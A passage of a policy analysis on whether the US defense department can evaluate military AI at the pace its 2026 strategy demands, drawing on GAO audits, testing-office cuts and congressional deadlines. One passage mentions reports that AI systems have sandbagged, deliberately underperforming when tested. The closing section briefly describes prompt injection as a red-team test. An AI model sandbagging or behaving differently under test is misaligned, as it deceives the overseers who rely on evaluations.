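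The command could still become a much more lasting commitment than the January strategy. Officers who build careers in robotics will want the command to survive, and a later defense secretary couldn't easily abolish a headquarters that Congress had established in law. But Congress hasn't yet authorized it. If legislation doesn't arrive, the memo says, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let him start sooner, but it would also leave the next secretary free to undo the arrangement.

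## Can the department test AI at the pace it has set?

Assaad says the strategy lacks "technical rigour". Hegseth did call testing a "blocker", but the people who carry out a hasty order may still test thoroughly. Whether they can do so depends on how many testers the department has, what tools and data they have, and how long each model stays in service. The public evidence suggests the department has far too few testers for Hegseth's pace, though part of the shortage predates his strategy.

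### Two approvals for two different risks

Software needs separate checks for whether it can let an intruder into a military network and whether it gives wrong answers. In a security authorization, reviewers examine a fixed version of a program and decide whether it would endanger the network that hosts it. In a capability evaluation, testers find out whether the system does what its maker claims, in what conditions, and how it fails. A detector that mistakes buses for tanks could easily get a security authorization that an excellent detector could be denied.

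In the SpaceX speech, as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth grouped authority to operate with test and evaluation among the barriers that he said were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He has a strong case about security authorization, which can take longer than a model stays current. Congress has put into law both continuous authorization and reciprocity, under which one office accepts another's approval. But Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported an authorization in under six months, and "reciprocity" often still meant repeating the whole review.

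Even Kane and Chaudhry want the department to approve models faster. They would give frequently updated models provisional approval by default and then monitor them continuously. But they would not relax the capability evaluation, and they argue that a model without a proven accuracy score against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell".

### How much work is a capability test?

A new version of an AI tool can be better on average but worse at one important job, so testers have to repeat the evaluation for each version. If a tool makes no serious errors in 300 representative cases, testers can be about 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below 1%, because a tool with a 1% rate would get through 300 cases without one only about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

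For object detection, most of the work comes at the start. Once analysts have labeled several thousand images and withheld them from the companies, they can test each new model on those images in hours. A model that drafts operations orders is harder to test because there is no answer key, so an experienced officer has to read every draft. If each draft takes two hours, 300 drafts take 600 hours, and four officers would need about a month, the whole of Hegseth's 30-day limit for new models. If five companies each released a new model every three months, grading would occupy about seven people full time.

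These figures are invented and cover only one kind of task, but they suggest that a department that hires testers could test at roughly Hegseth's pace. The testers would also have to watch for models that behave differently when tested. The think tank CNAS (2026) warned that AI systems have "sandbagged", or deliberately underperformed, in tests.

### Responsible AI

The department's program for making AI safe and trustworthy, called Responsible AI, grew out of ethical principles from 2020. In 2021 the deputy secretary set six "tenets" for applying them, and in 2022 the department published a plan with 64 tasks. The program was partly meant to speed up adoption, on the theory that people use tools they trust.

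The best public account of the program's condition is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. CDAO officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

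CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which was supposed to build trust through testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten authorized posts that month. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the posts date from a 2023 memo and that officials didn't expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished. Kane and Chaudhry write that the division had begun to build clearer testing processes in the spring, then lost staff to a buyout program and an order to return to the office.

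The division writes guidance and leaves most of the work to the armed services and agencies, so having three people for 378 uses is less of a problem than it sounds. But the services and agencies need a way to share what they learn, and the council meant to provide one did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four services and agencies told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The council has met again since, but it has no charter defining its duties or how often it meets.

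The gap began before Hegseth took office and ended five months before he issued the strategy, so the strategy can't have caused it. But it means he ordered the department to speed up when its arrangements for checking AI were already weak.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services, about one AI use each. These uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

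| Question | Answers from the ten offices |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Would someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three didn't know |
| Did the system's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Had the office set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in its guidance? | Nine yes |

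NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) emphasized the six offices that had identified risks. That is arguably the most reassuring answer in the survey, because those offices must have looked for risks to find them. The four that had found none are more worrying, unless their projects were too new to have been assessed properly or carried little risk. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding department instruction.

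GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. The offices answered between June and August 2025, before the strategy existed. They described their own safeguards, and nobody measured whether the ten systems worked.

A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models. In May the department agreed to put eight companies' products on its classified networks. Both problems would make those products harder to test there.

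According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That definition concerns what a vendor permits, and an unrestricted model can still be wrong. In August 2025, the department had moved CDAO under Emil Michael's research and engineering office. Michael also runs the Barrier Removal Board, so he now oversees both the removal of obstacles to AI and the office that writes the guidance on testing it.

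GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and act on the division's staffing, and the department agreed to both. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October. Eight days is too short to hire anyone, though a charter shouldn't take long to write.

### The independent testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is more independent than CDAO, since the director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over weapons testing, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The armed services run most of their own tests, and DOT&E's staff oversee those tests and judge whether the weapons work.

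On 27 May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered DOT&E's authorized civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 and gave the office seven days to end its contractor support. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows where the cuts fell and how far the office has recovered.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
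| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to only 89, perhaps because GAO left out units that Hegseth abolished. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that one of those units handled emerging technologies. Compared with the full 126, the office's civilian posts were down 76% in June 2025 and 64% in January 2026. Kane and Chaudhry's "roughly in half" probably includes military staff. The cyber team has nearly recovered, while the land warfare team has about a quarter of its former posts.

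DOT&E oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 the next year. That is about two programs per civilian post before the cut and almost four in January 2026, despite the shorter list. The list shrank partly because of the cuts and partly because some programs had finished testing, ended or merged. But staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

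According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*, Hegseth said he was removing redundant functions that the law didn't require and that slowed deployment of the best systems. He expected to save $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes, but it also documented a loss of people who might notice a fault. It did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the changes, and it did not count how many of the 173 programs use AI.

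AI projects may also go without DOT&E oversight because of how the department buys them. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 "middle tier" programs, which use a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. DOT&E's staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law. The strategy's pace-setting projects are also quick prototypes, and Hegseth has published nothing that guarantees DOT&E will see them.

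The public will now find it harder to learn what DOT&E discovers. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to restore them. The reports were all unclassified and foreign governments have presumably kept copies, so removing them does little to protect secrets.

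### What a waiver can't supply

Kane and Chaudhry argue mainly that the department has treated a shortage of capacity as a problem of too many rules. The Barrier Removal Board can let an office skip a step, but it can't provide someone competent to do it. They list shortfalls in workforce, computing power, data, evaluation and security authorization.

The department lacks machine learning engineers, and a new one may wait most of a year for a security clearance. It also lacks contract officers who know how to buy AI that is priced by usage, and operators trained to recognize when a model makes up plausible information. Its own computing facilities take six to eighteen months to accredit, or more than two years if they are classified or complex. It often can't use data from its own operations to train AI, because it didn't secure the rights in its contracts. It relies on benchmarks from vendors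 to evaluate AI, and the most recent public comparison of Maven with human analysts dates from 2024.

Waivers could help more than Kane and Chaudhry suggest. The board could shorten the procedures for clearances, accreditation and authorization where the department made the rules itself. Their argument is much stronger for evaluation and staffing. If the board waives a test because nobody is available to run it, the department gets the model sooner but knows less about it.

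Chaudhry might be expected to want more testing because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. GAO does not campaign on the issue, and its auditors found several of the same gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported that the department did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, including what to put in contracts about data rights and testing. The department agreed to start doing so. An earlier GAO review had asked it for a timeline to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. Until it finishes that work, the department can hardly know how many testers it lacks.

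GAO's work also suggests that testing and speed are not necessarily opposed. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the department change its test policies to involve testers early and have them test repeatedly as a design develops, so that engineers can fix faults when repairs cost less. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the department had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

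Kane and Chaudhry suggest using the strategy's own methods to build testing capacity. They want Hegseth to make it an extra pace-setting project, with a budget, a single leader and monthly reviews of engineers hired and computing power delivered. They would pick the leader from the Responsible AI office, which they admit is already depleted.

### What Congress ordered

Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had missed its deadlines for three bodies that Congress authorized in the fiscal year 2026 defense act: an evaluation team, a testing sandbox and what they call a governance subcommittee. The third appears to be the act's AI Futures Steering Committee. *The NDAA*, written by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the details.

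| Body | Purpose | Deadline to create it | Next main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-functional team | Standard assessments of AI models | 1 June 2026 | Assessment framework, 1 June 2027 |
| Sandbox task force | Isolated systems where staff can learn, experiment and test | 1 April 2026 | Briefing to Congress, 1 August 2026 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Policy for advanced AI, up to human-level systems | 1 April 2026 | Report to Congress, 31 January 2027 |

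Kane and Chaudhry say that none of the three exists. Basumallik and colleagues were more cautious about the steering committee. They found no public sign of it by 30 June, but noted that the department doesn't have to announce its creation. Kane and Chaudhry's article still appears to be the latest public account of all three, so by early December the department had either not created them or not announced them.

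Even if the department had met every deadline, it would have no standard test for AI models today. Only the cross-functional team focuses mainly on assessing models. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the team's planned framework as covering performance standards, testing procedures and security, but the team has until June 2027 to finish it and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. A company that replaces its model every four months will have gone through six versions between the January 2026 strategy and January 2028.

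The act also defines a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year. A chatbot for drafting letters qualifies easily, while a targeting tool used by 300 officers might not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

Senators have proposed that the department also get information from its AI vendors. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. It would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying behavior by a model. These reports would help the department learn about dangers that only the vendor can see. They would help less with ordinary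 inaccuracy, since mislabeling one truck in twenty may not count as a vulnerability or worrying behavior.

### Is field use a test?

Hegseth's best reply is that troops can test AI by using it. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Defense News, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would rather buy some disappointing products than leave troops without a good one, and delay can also lead to deaths. That trade is sensible for a drone that may simply fail to take off. But the two risks are harder to separate in a targeting tool, because a fault that testers miss during acquisition can endanger people during operations.

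Field use shows soldiers not only how an enemy reacts but also whether a tool works with their radios and whether a tired operator can follow the screen. The shootdowns of 2003 exposed how badly the Patriot's automation and its operators worked together, which decades of testing had not done. More laboratory tests of the same kind might not have helped. But three people died in those shootdowns, which is why a military would want to learn as much as it can before a war.

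Operators will report a tool that crashes, but using a tool is a much worse way to find mistakes that nobody notices. Operators may even praise a tool that is confidently wrong. If a detector misses a missile launcher hidden under trees, the analyst who relies on it may never know the launcher was there. If it labels a farm truck as a military one and a missile destroys the truck, the strike may be recorded as a success.

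Rare failures are also easy to miss. A tool that fails seriously once in 100 uses, on average, has a 37% chance of no serious failures in its first 100 uses. A swarm that fails in one flight out of ten has a 35% chance of completing ten trial flights without a failure, and its software may have changed by the next quarterly trial. A commander could therefore honestly report that a system had never failed and still overestimate its safety.

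A field trial can still be a good test if someone designs it as one. The unit could run a new tool alongside its existing method without acting on the new tool's advice, record both sets of answers and have analysts check a random sample against better evidence. The tool's version would have to stay the same throughout. This would give the department an error rate in realistic conditions without the tool's mistakes harming anyone.

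Kane and Chaudhry propose similar experiments. They want testers to compare each new version with human analysts on classified operational data, and to measure how closely operators check its output at wartime speed. Testers would also attack the models with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document for the model to read. Kane and Chaudhry suggest that MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations, could lead the work if Congress paid for it. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test and evaluation hubs in its draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027. These could add some capacity, but they would need the same scarce engineers.
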